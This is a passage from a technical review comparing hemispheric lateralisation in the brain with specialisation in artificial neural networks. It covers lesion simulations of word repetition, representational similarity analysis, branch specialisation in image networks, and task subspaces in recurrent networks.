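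Units in the network's larger pathway were also more active on average, so an index based on total hidden activity would show a larger asymmetry toward that side than one based on the number of units.

### Lasting impairment from damage to one side

For the main lesion study, Chang and Lambon Ralph used the version with 60 units on the left and 30 on the right in each layer. They removed some units from the first hidden layer on one side and added random noise to the connections into and out of that layer. As Welbourne and Lambon Ralph did with their reading network, they then retrained the network, using another 100,000 word presentations. For the first 10,000, they limited how well the surviving units in the damaged layer could learn, to imitate the period just after a stroke. The results were similar without this limit.

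After the researchers removed half of the left layer, the network at first failed almost completely, then improved slowly and levelled off below its original accuracy. Removing half of the right layer caused only a small drop, and the network recovered quickly. When the researchers repeated the experiment at ten levels of damage, the network largely recovered from damage to the left layer up to about 35 per cent, but had lasting problems beyond that. It recovered well from damage to the right layer at every level.

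They compared this with figures from *How right hemisphere damage after stroke can impair speech comprehension* (Gajardo-Vidal, Lorca-Puls and colleagues, 2018), which covers right-handed people tested between three months and ten years after a stroke. Word repetition was impaired in 151 of 307 people with damage on the left (49 per cent) and 5 of 93 with damage on the right (5 per cent). The left-sided strokes were larger on average, at 68 cubic centimetres against 49, but that is unlikely to account for a ninefold difference. The network is somewhat too resistant to damage on the right, since a few patients have lasting trouble. Chang and Lambon Ralph suggest that this version may rely too little on the right pathway.

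Both pathways take part in repeating words before the damage. But a neuropsychologist who tested only the retrained networks would see lasting impairment after damage to the left and hardly any after damage to the right, and would probably conclude that repeating words is a left-sided function. The impairment that remains after retraining depends on how much the damaged side used to contribute and how well the rest of the network can take over. Both factors make damage to the left more harmful, because the left pathway is larger, so it contributes more before the damage and has more capacity to take over from the right than the right has to take over from it.

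Chang and Lambon Ralph attribute the difference to this spare capacity, but the number of surviving units can't fully explain it. Removing half of the left layer leaves 30 units on each side, or 60 in total, and the network recovers only partly. Removing the entire right layer also leaves 60, and the network recovers well. Perhaps this is because the 60 units in the left layer had already learned most of the task and still had their original connections. When half of the left layer was removed, half of the remaining units had noisy connections and the other half had learned only a minor part of the task.

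*On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* points out that if a network's behaviour depends on how researchers implement the damage, their method is part of the explanation for that behaviour. This may be another reason the noise matters. Chang and Lambon Ralph increased the noise and the number of missing units together, so their main results don't separate the two effects.

Some evidence from patients suggests that damage on the right often causes temporary problems. In the data from Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues, 35 of 83 people with right-sided strokes reported difficulty understanding in the first year. These reports are weaker evidence than a test of repetition, because they rely on memory and concern comprehension. Other evidence suggests that the right hemisphere contributes to language after recovery. When people with aphasia from a left-sided stroke have a second stroke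 on the right, the language they have regained often gets worse.

A network that only repeats words cannot show whether the right hemisphere matters more for other language tasks. Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues found that 12 of the 93 people with right-sided strokes had trouble matching a spoken sentence to a picture, more than twice as many as had trouble repeating words. They traced many of these problems to damage in and around the right frontal lobe, including an area that healthy people use when a task demands a lot of working memory. The network's vocabulary is 200 short words, with no meanings or sentences, so nothing in it corresponds to this role.

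### Damage to one side and damage to both

Damage to one side can fail to reveal a function that both sides share, even without relearning. In *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues trained a network to link the names, appearances and other features of 48 objects. Its hidden units formed two halves with few connections between them. Removing every connection to and from one half had a fairly small effect on how well the network matched words to pictures. Removing half of the connections on each side, the same total damage, had a severe effect.

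They explained why with a simpler version of the network. To match a word to a picture, the pattern that the word produces in the hidden units has to resemble the pattern that the picture produces. The cosine measures this resemblance, and is 1 when two patterns differ only in strength. Suppose that it starts at 1 and that a lesion leaves a fraction *a* of the connections into the left half and a fraction *b* of those into the right. Within each half, the cosine falls on average to the fraction that remains. The patterns also become weaker, so a badly damaged half has less influence on the total. Combining the two effects gives:

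cosine = (a² + b²) / (a + b)

If each side loses half its connections, the cosine is (0.25 + 0.25)/1, or 0.5. If one side loses all its connections, it is (0 + 1)/1, or 1. If one side loses half its connections and the other is intact, it is (0.25 + 1)/1.5, or 0.83, so in this respect losing half of one side's connections is worse than losing all of them. The formula assumes that the sides start out equal, so it would underestimate the harm from losing a dominant side.

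Real patients show a similar difference. After surgery to remove the front of one temporal lobe, most people still have normal accuracy on standard tests of word and picture meaning, but disease that affects both lobes causes severe problems. However, the surgical patients take two to three times as long as healthy older people, even on the simpler tests. *The impact of bilateral versus unilateral anterior temporal lobe damage* likewise reports a mild general impairment after damage to either side, and concludes that the two lobes work as a single system. Measuring speed as well as accuracy can therefore reveal a lobe's contribution that accuracy alone misses.

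Sajid, Holmes and colleagues (2021) modelled another way to recover in *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms*. Their simulation of word repetition has a preferred system and a less precise backup. They disconnected the preferred system and prevented the simulation from relearning the connections. Accuracy fell sharply, then settled at about 51 per cent as the simulation switched to the backup. Guessing among its five words would give 20 per cent. Partial damage to both systems left accuracy at about 43 per cent.

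Sajid and colleagues describe the partial damage as much more devastating than the complete disconnection, but the two lesions were not equally severe. On a scale where 1 is intact, the partial lesion cut the precision of both systems to 0.1, while the complete disconnection left the backup at its normal 0.9. The simulation still shows that some recovery is possible without retuning any connections if another route already exists.

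### Activity and patterns during recovery

After a mild lesion to the left side of Chang and Lambon Ralph's network, output activation shifted to the right early in recovery and later returned to the left. *Neural Bases of Language Recovery After Stroke Can Only Be Fully Understood* (Hillis, 2025) describes a study that found a similar pattern in 14 people with aphasia. They had very little language activity in the first few days after a stroke. Two to three weeks later, it had increased, mostly on the right, and after some months the normal left-sided pattern had returned.

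With larger left lesions, the network's activation stayed on the right and its accuracy stayed lower. That could explain why some studies of patients associate right-sided activity with poor recovery. A large left lesion can cause both, so the activity itself may do no harm.

A laterality index based on activity would be misleading during this recovery. After the researchers removed half of the left layer, the right pathway produced more output activation than the left throughout. But accuracy barely changed while the right pathway's activation was rising quickly, and most of the improvement came long after that activation had levelled off.

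Chang and Lambon Ralph therefore also used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method set out in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). RSA compares the patterns of activity for different items, regardless of the overall level of activity. Fischer-Baum, Jang and Kajander (2017), in *The Cognitive Neuroplasticity of Reading Recovery following Chronic Stroke*, explain the idea with letters. If a brain region responds with similar patterns to d and b, which have similar shapes, it probably represents shapes. If it responds with similar patterns to d and D, which look different but are the same letter, it probably represents the identity of letters.

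In the network, the analysis works as follows:

1. Record the pattern of activity in one hidden layer for each word.
2. For every pair of words, calculate how different the two patterns are, as 1 minus their correlation. With 200 words there are 19,900 pairs.
3. Do the same for the patterns at the output.
4. Correlate the two sets of differences. The result is high if words that are similar at the output are also similar in the hidden layer.

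The table shows an invented example with three words.

| Pair of words | Difference at the output | Difference in layer A | Difference in layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, cap | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| cat, dog | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| cap, dog | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Layer A has an RSA score of 0.99 because it also represents "cat" and "cap" as similar. Layer B scores −0.40. The layers could be equally active, and the average difference between words is 0.7 in both, but only layer A organises the words by sound.

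Chang and Lambon Ralph then measured how closely activation and RSA scores followed accuracy over time, first as the undamaged network learned and then as each damaged network relearned. These are the correlations with accuracy, using RSA scores from the first hidden layer. Mild, moderate and severe lesions removed 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the units.

| Measure | Undamaged | Left, mild | Left, moderate | Left, severe | Right, severe |
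|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left output activation | 0.23 | −0.29 | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.23 |
| Right output activation | −0.48 | −0.37 | −0.04 | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| Left RSA score | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Right RSA score | −0.04 | −0.05 | 0.28 | 0.64 | −0.08 |

Activation was a poor guide to accuracy, and in most cases the two were negatively correlated. The RSA scores were more informative. After mild damage to the left side, accuracy rose with the left layer's score. With more severe damage, accuracy depended less on the left score and more on the right. After the moderate lesion, the left score started below the right score but later overtook it, even though activation remained higher on the right.

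Chang and Lambon Ralph attribute this to two stages of relearning. The connections first strengthen overall, which raises activity, and only later become tuned to produce the right sounds. A highly active pathway may therefore be helping to produce the right sounds, or its connections may have strengthened without yet being tuned.

RSA's better performance is unsurprising, since it compares each hidden layer with the output, and accuracy depends on the output. The correlations also measure change over time rather than contribution, so a right pathway whose patterns were useful but stayed the same throughout would have a correlation near zero. A researcher would still have to disable a layer to find out how much it contributes at a given moment.

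Chang and Lambon Ralph compared the severe left lesion in their network with a patient, CH, from the study by Fischer-Baum and colleagues. CH was a 52-year-old man whose stroke had damaged 38 per cent of his left hemisphere. He could read 48 of 80 common words aloud but none of 20 made-up ones. In healthy readers, a region low in the left hemisphere represents the identity and order of letters, while the matching region on the right represents what words look like. In CH, the right-hand region had shifted towards representing letters. Activity alone could not have shown this shift, because higher activity there could have meant only that he was relying more on the appearance of words.

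In the model, too, the RSA score was higher on the left before damage and higher on the right after a severe left lesion. But CH is only one patient, and he was reading, while the network was repeating words. *Concept-Level Semantic Representations Remain Decodable in Chronic Post-Stroke Aphasia* has since used RSA to study people with aphasia as they silently thought of the features of things, which tests meaning rather than the network's predictions about repeating words.

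Patients' scans are difficult to compare with any model. *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia* (Wilson and Schneck, 2020) reviewed 86 imaging studies and found methodological limitations, including differences in how well people performed the task in the scanner. A patient who is struggling may have unusual activity because the task is hard, not because language has moved. The model's emphasis on lesion size also doesn't fit all the evidence. Hillis cites a study of 76 people with chronic aphasia in which right-sided activity was not associated with lesion size. Hillis also describes two women of similar age, with very similar damage around Broca's area, who had different activity during a spelling task three days after their strokes.

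Activation may be more informative in people than in the network. Schneck, Levy and colleagues (2026) report in *Independent contributions of language activations in left and right temporal cortex* that activity on each side contributes independently to how well patients with aphasia do.

### Connecting the two pathways

One theory of lateralisation holds that the hemispheres suppress each other through the corpus callosum. If so, damage to the left hemisphere could free the right hemisphere to take over some language. Chang and Lambon Ralph's main results don't require suppression, because they come from a version of the network in which the two pathways aren't connected to each other. The right pathway does less because it is smaller and the left learns more of the task.

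The researchers then added connections between matching layers on the two sides, using either 30 or 70 per cent of the possible connections. Training could make each connection excitatory or inhibitory, and not all of them became inhibitory. In another version, they allowed only inhibitory connections, and training left nearly all of these close to zero, so the two pathways worked almost independently. That network was more strongly lateralised to the left and less resistant to damage.

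With unrestricted connections, the networks still recovered to about the same accuracy as before. Networks with more connections were active more evenly across the two sides after damage and recovery, and behaved more like a single pathway. Severe damage to the right side now did more harm early in recovery, although the right pathway still had only 30 of the 90 units in each layer. How necessary the right side seemed therefore depended partly on its connections to the left, and on how soon after the damage the researchers tested the network.

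The corpus callosum is far more complicated than these connections, so the simulation can't rule out suppression in the brain. Chang and Lambon Ralph say they know of no direct evidence for it in language, although there is some for movement. They cite a magnetic stimulation experiment that disrupted the front of the left temporal lobe in healthy people while they processed word meanings. Activity increased in the matching region on the right, as the suppression theory predicts. But a statistical model of the scans suggested that the right region was exciting the left one more strongly than before, and showed no sign of inhibition between them.

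## Specialised branches in image networks, and whether other networks have a left and a right

Chang and Lambon Ralph decided beforehand how much of their network to put on each side, but an earlier image network, AlexNet, developed two specialised sides without anyone planning it. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) introduced AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They divided it between two graphics processors to speed up training, which created two branches that could not exchange information until after the second layer. After training, the first layer of one branch held black-and-white Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at a particular angle, while the first layer of the other held filters for broad areas of colour.

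Voss and colleagues (2021) report in *Branch Specialization* that retraining AlexNet produces the same division every time. The division also appears in other networks whose first few layers are split in two, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. They suspect a feedback loop, but did not test this. If the early part of a branch has slightly more colour filters, the later part learns to use colour, which makes further colour filters more useful. AlexNet's later layers are split too, but the pattern there is so faint that it could be noise.

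Other networks have clearer specialisation in later layers. Most layers of InceptionV1, another image network, have four parallel branches of different sizes. In one layer, all 30 neurons for curves, circles, spirals and similar shapes are in a branch with 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. The chance of this happening at random is below 1 in 10²⁰. In the previous layer, all nine neurons that distinguish colour from black-and-white are in a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. Voss and colleagues probably noticed these patterns before calculating the odds, which makes the odds look more extreme than they should, but not by enough to matter here.

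A more serious problem is that both branches use larger filters than their neighbours (5×5 instead of 3×3 or 1×1), and some features may need a large filter. Voss and colleagues reply that the two layers contain fairly similar features, yet the large-filter branch specialises in colour in one and in curves in the other. Filter size may therefore contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation. AlexNet avoids this problem because its two branches had the same design. The branches specialise without branch-specific instructions. In a comment published with the article, the neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes say that many of their colleagues would expect each area of the cortex to need its own developmental instructions.

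### The same division without branches

Voss and colleagues wondered whether branches only expose a division that ordinary networks already have. They examined the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. This invented example shows the sizes of the weights from four filters to two neurons in the next layer.

| | Edge filter 1 | Colour filter 1 | Edge filter 2 | Colour filter 2 |
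|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Neuron B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The table ignores signs, as Voss and colleagues did, because a weight of −0.9 is as strong a connection as one of 0.9. They then used singular value decomposition, which rewrites a table as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern is a set of row scores multiplied by a set of column scores. Two patterns are enough here:

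size of weight = 0.5 + 0.4 × (row score) × (column score)

The row scores are +1 for A and −1 for B, and the column scores are +1 for the edge filters and −1 for the colour filters. The 0.5 is the average strength of the connections, and the second term describes which neurons connect to which. The column scores separate the edge filters from the colour filters, although the calculation used no information about what any filter responds to.

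In InceptionV1, the main pattern of this kind separated colour filters from black-and-white ones, whether the network had learned from photographs of objects or of places. The next pattern seemed to separate fine detail from coarse. If branches expose existing divisions, a layer with four branches should divide by detail as well as by colour. Voss and colleagues tested this by training a small network. Its four branches specialised in fine black-and-white detail, medium and mostly black-and-white detail, medium colour detail, and coarse colour. The result comes from a single network and was judged by eye, but the prediction could easily have failed.

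Edge and colour filters alternate in the example, but shuffling the columns would make no difference because each score would move with its filter. The method can therefore find organisation among neurons that are in no meaningful order. In an ordinary layer, a colour filter is as likely to be the first neuron as the fiftieth, so a map of active positions would look random. The groups appear only when "close together" means "connected to the same neurons". The analysis does not show what either group is needed for.

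### Halves trained for different goals

Rajagopalan, Rawlinson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning in a bilateral brain with hemispheric specialisation*, deliberately made two halves specialise. They started from the finding that people shown a large letter made up of small ones detect the small letters faster if the image goes to the left hemisphere, and the large letter faster if it goes to the right. Their images fall into 100 fine categories, such as "shark", within 20 coarse ones. They trained a "left" network on the fine labels and a "right" network on the coarse labels, froze both, and trained a final layer to classify images from their combined features.

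The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly when the halves are built with each of two standard designs, ResNet and VGG. The ensemble averages the answers of two ordinary networks, each trained on both kinds of label.

| Network | ResNet, fine | ResNet, coarse | VGG, fine | VGG, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unspecialised half | 67.8 | 78.3 | 53.1 | 66.9 |
| Two unspecialised halves, trained together | 68.8 | 78.8 | 53.1 | 66.4 |
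| Two specialised halves | 71.4 | 80.7 | 56.1 | 71.6 |
| Ensemble | 72.2 | 81.8 | 57.8 | 70.7 |

The specialised pair beat the unspecialised pair every time but lost to the ensemble in three of the four comparisons. Rajagopalan and colleagues conclude that specialisation matters. However, they trained the specialised halves separately and the unspecialised halves together, so the benefit may come from separate training. The ensemble also did well, and its members were trained separately but without different goals. A fairer comparison would use two unspecialised halves trained separately and joined with the same kind of final layer.

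The halves also divided the work less neatly than their names suggest. A ResNet half trained only on coarse labels got 75.9 per cent of them right, fewer than a half trained on both coarse and fine labels. Features learned for fine categories helped with coarse ones, and features learned for coarse categories helped with fine ones. The joined network was sometimes right when each half alone was wrong, so testing the halves separately would have missed some of what they could do together.

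### No mirror positions

In all these networks, someone built the branches or halves. An ordinary layer has none, and the order of its units is arbitrary. Suppose a network has two hidden units and calculates

output = 2 × f(3x) + 5 × f(x)

where f is the fixed function each unit applies. Swapping the units, along with their weights, gives 5 × f(x) + 2 × f(3x), which is the same output for every x. A layer of n units has n! possible orders, or 3,628,800 for just ten units. With several hidden layers the numbers multiply, to n₁! × n₂! × … , a result that *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) credits to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990.

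A laterality index would be meaningless for a layer whose units can be reordered without changing what the network does. If four units have activities of 5, 1, 5 and 1, and the first two count as "left", then L and R are both 6 and the index is 0. Reordering the units as 5, 5, 1, 1 makes L = 10 and R = 2, so the index becomes 8/12, or 0.67.

Brains don't have this problem because anatomy fixes which regions are homologous before anyone measures their activity, although matching exact points between those regions may be hard, as Gotts and colleagues found. The picture given to an image network has a left and a right, but a convolutional layer applies the same filters to both sides. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes several designs that stop units from being interchangeable. A unit in such a network has a fixed identity, but it still has no mirror partner.

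### Left-right asymmetry in papers on language models

Some papers about language models have "left-right asymmetry" or "left lateralization" in their titles, which could suggest that the models have a dominant side. The sides in these papers belong to people's brains. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2024), in *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity*, used scans of 49 English speakers listening to *The Little Prince*. They gave a language model the same text and used its activity to predict the average listener's brain activity:

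1. For each voxel, fit a weighted sum of the model's activities to the scans from eight of the nine parts of the recording.
2. Use it to predict the ninth part, and correlate the prediction with the real signal.
3. Repeat for each part, then average the correlations over the voxels in each hemisphere.
4. Subtract the right hemisphere's average from the left's.

The same model supplies the predictions for both hemispheres. Reordering its units would reorder the fitted weights and leave every correlation unchanged, so the result cannot show that the model has a left or a right.

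In earlier studies, small models predicted activity in both hemispheres about equally well, which was odd given how often aphasia follows damage to the left hemisphere. Across 28 models, from 124 million to 14.2 billion parameters, the advantage in predicting the left hemisphere grew with the logarithm of the model's size (r = 0.89).

In *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026) then followed a single model through ten stages of training. The difference between the hemispheres in how well the model predicted brain activity emerged as the model began to give grammatical sentences higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones. It did not track progress in arithmetic, matching brackets, or tests of knowledge and reasoning. They found similar results in French and Chinese. Grammar may therefore explain the difference, but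 other abilities that they did not test could have emerged at the same time.

### What could stand in for a homologue

To calculate something like a laterality index for a network, a researcher has to choose what will replace left and right, and the meaning of the index depends on that choice.

**Parallel branches** with the same design come closest to hemispheres, and the index would show which branch does more of a task. In *Spontaneous Emerging Preference in Two-tower Language Model*, He and Toyoizumi (2022) trained two identical language models side by side with a shared output, then measured how well each one alone could predict each word. One was better with verbs, prepositions and adverbs, and the other with names. In two runs of the largest version, the differences between the towers on the 5,000 most common words correlated at 0.94. The asymmetry was therefore consistent, but either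 tower could take either role, so there was no consistent left or right. He and Toyoizumi could name the towers only after training, when they called the better predictor overall "primary".

**Experts** are alternative blocks of neurons within a layer, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) calculates an index for each expert from how heavily the router uses it for Hebrew and for English. Experts with values above 0.1 count as Hebrew-specific and those below −0.1 as English-specific, which made 18 of one model's 128 experts Hebrew-specific, 16 English-specific and 94 shared. The index resembles a laterality index, but it compares one expert's use across two languages, whereas a laterality index compares two parts on the same task. It also measures only how much the router uses an expert, which doesn't show whether the model needs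 that expert to process the language.

An expert's boundaries may not match a function's, either. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) looked for neurons exclusive to one subject area. On average, between 13 and 23 per cent of experts held 66 to 83 per cent of an area's exclusive neurons, and the other 17 to 34 per cent were in the remaining experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that experts mostly specialise in narrow operations, such as completing word endings, so tests based on broad subjects may miss what they do.

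Attention heads in one layer all add to the same residual stream, so their contributions are comparable. But a layer with 12 heads has 66 possible pairs, and there is no reason to treat any of them as homologous. It makes more sense to compare a head with all the others in its layer, which would show how much of the layer's output comes from that head.

**Comparing the same layer in two training runs** is like comparing one person's left hemisphere with another's. The researcher first has to match the units. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) reorders one network's units to line up with the other's. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each head's attention patterns with those of every head in the same layer of another run, and keeps the best match. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was 1.0 in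 layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. Two heads can share the same best match, so even a high score does not guarantee a one-to-one counterpart.

A specialised head's position in one training run does little to predict its position in another. Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, found that specialised heads in video models tend to recur in the first block, but which heads specialise within that block is no more consistent across runs than chance. Runs can also differ in how concentrated a function is. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares ten runs of a small language model that ended with similar abilities. The best single head was enough to produce the answer on 99.4 per cent of prompts in one run and 23.6 per cent in another. A researcher who studied only the former might conclude that this network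 design localises the function in one head.

### Modules found from weights

Components can be grouped by their connections even if they have no counterparts. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) divided networks into groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Trained networks were often easier to divide this way than copies with the same weights shuffled within each layer. The shuffled copies serve as a baseline, as random lesions do in lesion network mapping.

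Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, applies the idea to attention heads. A matrix W describes what one head can write to the residual stream, and a matrix R describes what a later head reads from it. The strength of their connection is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is high when the later head is most sensitive to the directions in which the earlier one writes most strongly, and 0 when it reads none of them. Wang kept the unusually strong connections in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 heads, and sorted the heads into five groups. Each group spans at least eight of the 12 layers, so dividing the model by layer would have cut across all of them.

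One group of 30 heads included all five of the model's known induction heads. These help the model continue a repeated sequence by finding where the current token appeared earlier and copying the token that followed it. Wang tested the group on random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Fixing the outputs of the five induction heads at their average values removed 60.8 per cent of the model's advantage on the repeat. Doing the same to all 30 heads removed 94.7 per cent, compared with a median of 1.9 per cent for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

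The other 25 heads had little effect individually, so ablating one head at a time would have missed them. Wang takes this as evidence of redundancy. A stricter control would be to ablate the five induction heads together with 25 random ones, because heads that seem dispensable in an intact model may matter more once those five are ablated.

Weights show which attention heads could communicate, but not which ones actually do. *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured connections between heads both from the weights and from correlations in activity, which is how functional connectivity is measured in brains. The two measures were almost uncorrelated overall (0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.03 in GPT-2 small), though their correlation reached 0.20 within the later layers of GPT-2.

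Activity alone recovered some known organisation. Li and colleagues grouped GPT-2's attention heads by how their activity correlated on ordinary text, then compared the groups with the seven roles that earlier researchers had assigned to 26 heads in one task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agreement was 0.37 to 0.41, compared with about 0.17 when they shuffled the roles.

Heads may not be the right units to group. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weight matrices of a small language model into simple parts, each of which reads one direction and writes another. The paper compares this to singular value decomposition, but its method chooses parts by their effects on the model's output. For any input, the model should need only a few parts, and removing any combination of the others should leave the output intact, even if the combination is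 chosen to do the most harm. In the attention layers, the parts typically spanned several heads. Even a simple operation such as attending to the previous token was spread across heads, so an index calculated for each head would have divided it.

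## Recurrent networks whose tasks separate in directions but not in neurons

A function may be spread over many neurons or attention heads, so an index calculated for each one separately can miss it. Saha and colleagues looked for such functions in recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at every time step and can therefore hold information in memory. In some of these networks, few neurons are strongly selective for one task over another, yet deleting the right set of directions disrupts one task much more than the other.

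### A laterality index for two tasks

In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained single recurrent networks to perform 20 tasks, most of them based on experiments with animals. Saha and colleagues trained similar networks on 11 of these tasks. Each network has 256 neurons, and at every step a neuron's activity h changes like this:

h ← 0.8h + 0.2f(input)

Here the weighted input comes from outside the network and from its own neurons, and f is each neuron's fixed activation function. After training, the networks got more than 95 per cent of trials right on every task.

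Most of the comparison concerns two tasks. In "Anti", the network receives a stimulus in one direction and must respond in the opposite direction. In "DM1", it receives two overlapping stimuli and must report the direction of the stronger one. Saha and colleagues chose this pair because the tasks share no computation.

Yang and colleagues measured each neuron's preference between two tasks with an index called fractional task variance (FTV):

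FTV = (V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)

V_A and V_B are the variances of the neuron's activity across trials of task A and task B. The formula has the form of the laterality index, with two tasks in place of two hemispheres. It ranges from +1, for a neuron that varies only during task A, to −1, for one that varies only during task B. If a neuron's activity is equally often 1 or 5 in Anti trials, and equally often 2 or 4 in DM1 trials, the variances are 4 and 1, and FTV is 3/5, or 0.6.

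Because FTV compares variances, it doesn't show in which task a neuron is more active. A neuron that stays at 9 throughout Anti and moves between 1 and 2 during DM1 has an FTV of −1, although it is much more active during Anti. *Decoding the Enigma* (2023), which uses the index on models of working memory, describes a neuron with an FTV of 0 as equally active in both tasks, but strictly, the neuron's activity only varies equally in both. FTV also doesn't show whether a neuron is necessary for a task. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* tests this by calculating the same index for networks trained on choice tasks and then silencing groups of neurons to see which tasks the networks perform worse.

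### Why the activation function matters

Saha and colleagues trained some networks with the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), which is always positive and has no upper limit, and others with tanh, which runs from −1 to 1. They counted a neuron as specialised if its FTV was above 0.5 or below −0.5, meaning it varied more than three times as much in one task as in the other. With softplus, 74 per cent of neurons were specialised for Anti or DM1, and the FTV values formed two clusters near the ends of the scale. With tanh, 30 per cent were specialised, and the values formed one broad hump around zero.

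Yang and colleagues had seen the same contrast. They suggested that networks without clusters of specialised neurons might need to be analysed differently, by treating the whole network's activity as a point moving through a space.

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, offer an explanation for the contrast. Computations that could interfere with each other work best in perpendicular subspaces. Two patterns of activity are perpendicular if multiplying them neuron by neuron and adding the products gives zero. When no activity can be negative, no product can be negative, so the total is zero only if no neuron is active in both patterns, as with (1, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 1). Softplus activity never reaches zero, but it gets close enough for this to favour separate groups of neurons. Tanh allows negative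 activity, and the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular even though both neurons are active in both.

Driscoll and colleagues compared networks trained on 15 tasks and found that tanh networks grouped the tasks in much the same way as the other networks. They concluded that tanh networks also have clusters, but that these clusters are not aligned with individual neurons. This evidence came from patterns of activity, so it did not show what each cluster was needed for.

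They deleted clusters in a softplus network. Deleting one impaired only tasks with a delayed response, and deleting another mainly affected tasks with a response in the opposite direction. The clusters therefore served operations that several tasks shared. A neuron that prefers Anti to DM1 may likewise help reverse a direction, an operation that other tasks might also use.

### Two functions in the same two neurons

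Suppose a network uses a number a for one task and a number b for another, and stores them in two neurons:

h₁ = (a + b)/√2

h₂ = (a − b)/√2

Later parts of the network recover a as (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and b as (h₁ − h₂)/√2. If only a varies during the first task and only b varies, by the same amount, during the second, every neuron has an FTV of 0.

The table shows what happens to the recovered values when a = 4 and b = 2. Deleting a direction means subtracting the part of the activity that lies along it.

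| Deleted | Recovered a | Recovered b |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 |
| Neuron 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | 0 | 2 |
| Direction (1, −1)/√2 | 4 | 0 |

Deleting either neuron damages both values, so a researcher who deleted one neuron at a time would conclude that the two tasks share a mechanism. Deleting one direction at a time gives a perfect double dissociation. The two tests use the same network and differ only in the axes along which the researcher deletes activity.

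### Sets of neurons, rotations and linear maps

In a real network nobody knows the right directions in advance, so Saha and colleagues search for them:

1. Record the activity h of all 256 neurons during both tasks.
2. Learn a matrix Q that converts h into new coordinates, z = Qh, and divide these into a part for task A, a part for task B and a remainder. Training adjusts Q until a simple linear readout can produce the right answers for each task from that task's part alone.
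3. Run the network on 500 new trials of each task. At every time step, set the part for task A to zero, convert the coordinates back into neuron activities and let the network continue.
4. Do the same with the part for task B.

The restrictions on Q define three levels of modularity, each of which includes the one before. At the **unit level**, Q can only reorder neurons, so each part is a set of neurons. At the **orthogonal level**, Q can also rotate the space, as in the two-neuron example. At the **linear level**, Q can stretch and slant the axes too, but the search limits Q's condition number, the ratio of its greatest stretch to its smallest.

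A double dissociation index (DDI) scores the result. For each task, the selective drop is how much accuracy on that task falls after deleting its own part, and the collateral drop is how much it falls after deleting the other task's part.

DDI = smaller selective drop − larger collateral drop

Negative results count as 0. Using the worse of the two values in each case keeps one strong effect from hiding a weak or unselective one.

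These are the scores for Anti and DM1:

| What Q can do | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Choose sets of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotate | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Apply a limited linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, deleting the neurons with the strongest preferences did at least as much collateral damage as selective damage. A search for better sets of neurons raised the index only to 0.08. Rotation accounted for most of the improvement, so much of the separation already existed in perpendicular directions. Every rotation is also a linear map, so the softplus network's small decline from 0.73 with rotations to 0.70 with general linear maps shows that the search does not always find the best answer.

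The tanh score of 0.47 is for one pair of tasks, and it is the highest that Saha and colleagues found across all the subspace sizes and condition-number limits they tried. They also compared DM1 with a version that adds a delay between the stimuli, and with one in which the network must ignore some of the stimuli. The best linear scores for these pairs were between 0.00 and 0.05 in both kinds of network. We would expect such low scores if the tasks share their main computation, because anything that stops the network from comparing two stimuli should impair both tasks.

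Another experiment shows why the linear level can matter. Saha and colleagues trained ten tanh networks on a task in which motion and colour evidence arrive together and a signal indicates which to report. Sets of neurons and rotations gave scores near zero, whatever the size of the subspaces, but linear maps separated the two judgements. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Deleted | Motion | Colour |
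|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The selective drops are 0.364 and 0.314, and the collateral drops are 0.026 and 0.036, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or 0.278. That is fairly high, because a network that guesses between the two possible answers is still right half the time, so the index could hardly exceed 0.37. The last row shows that both judgements also depend on something outside the two subspaces.

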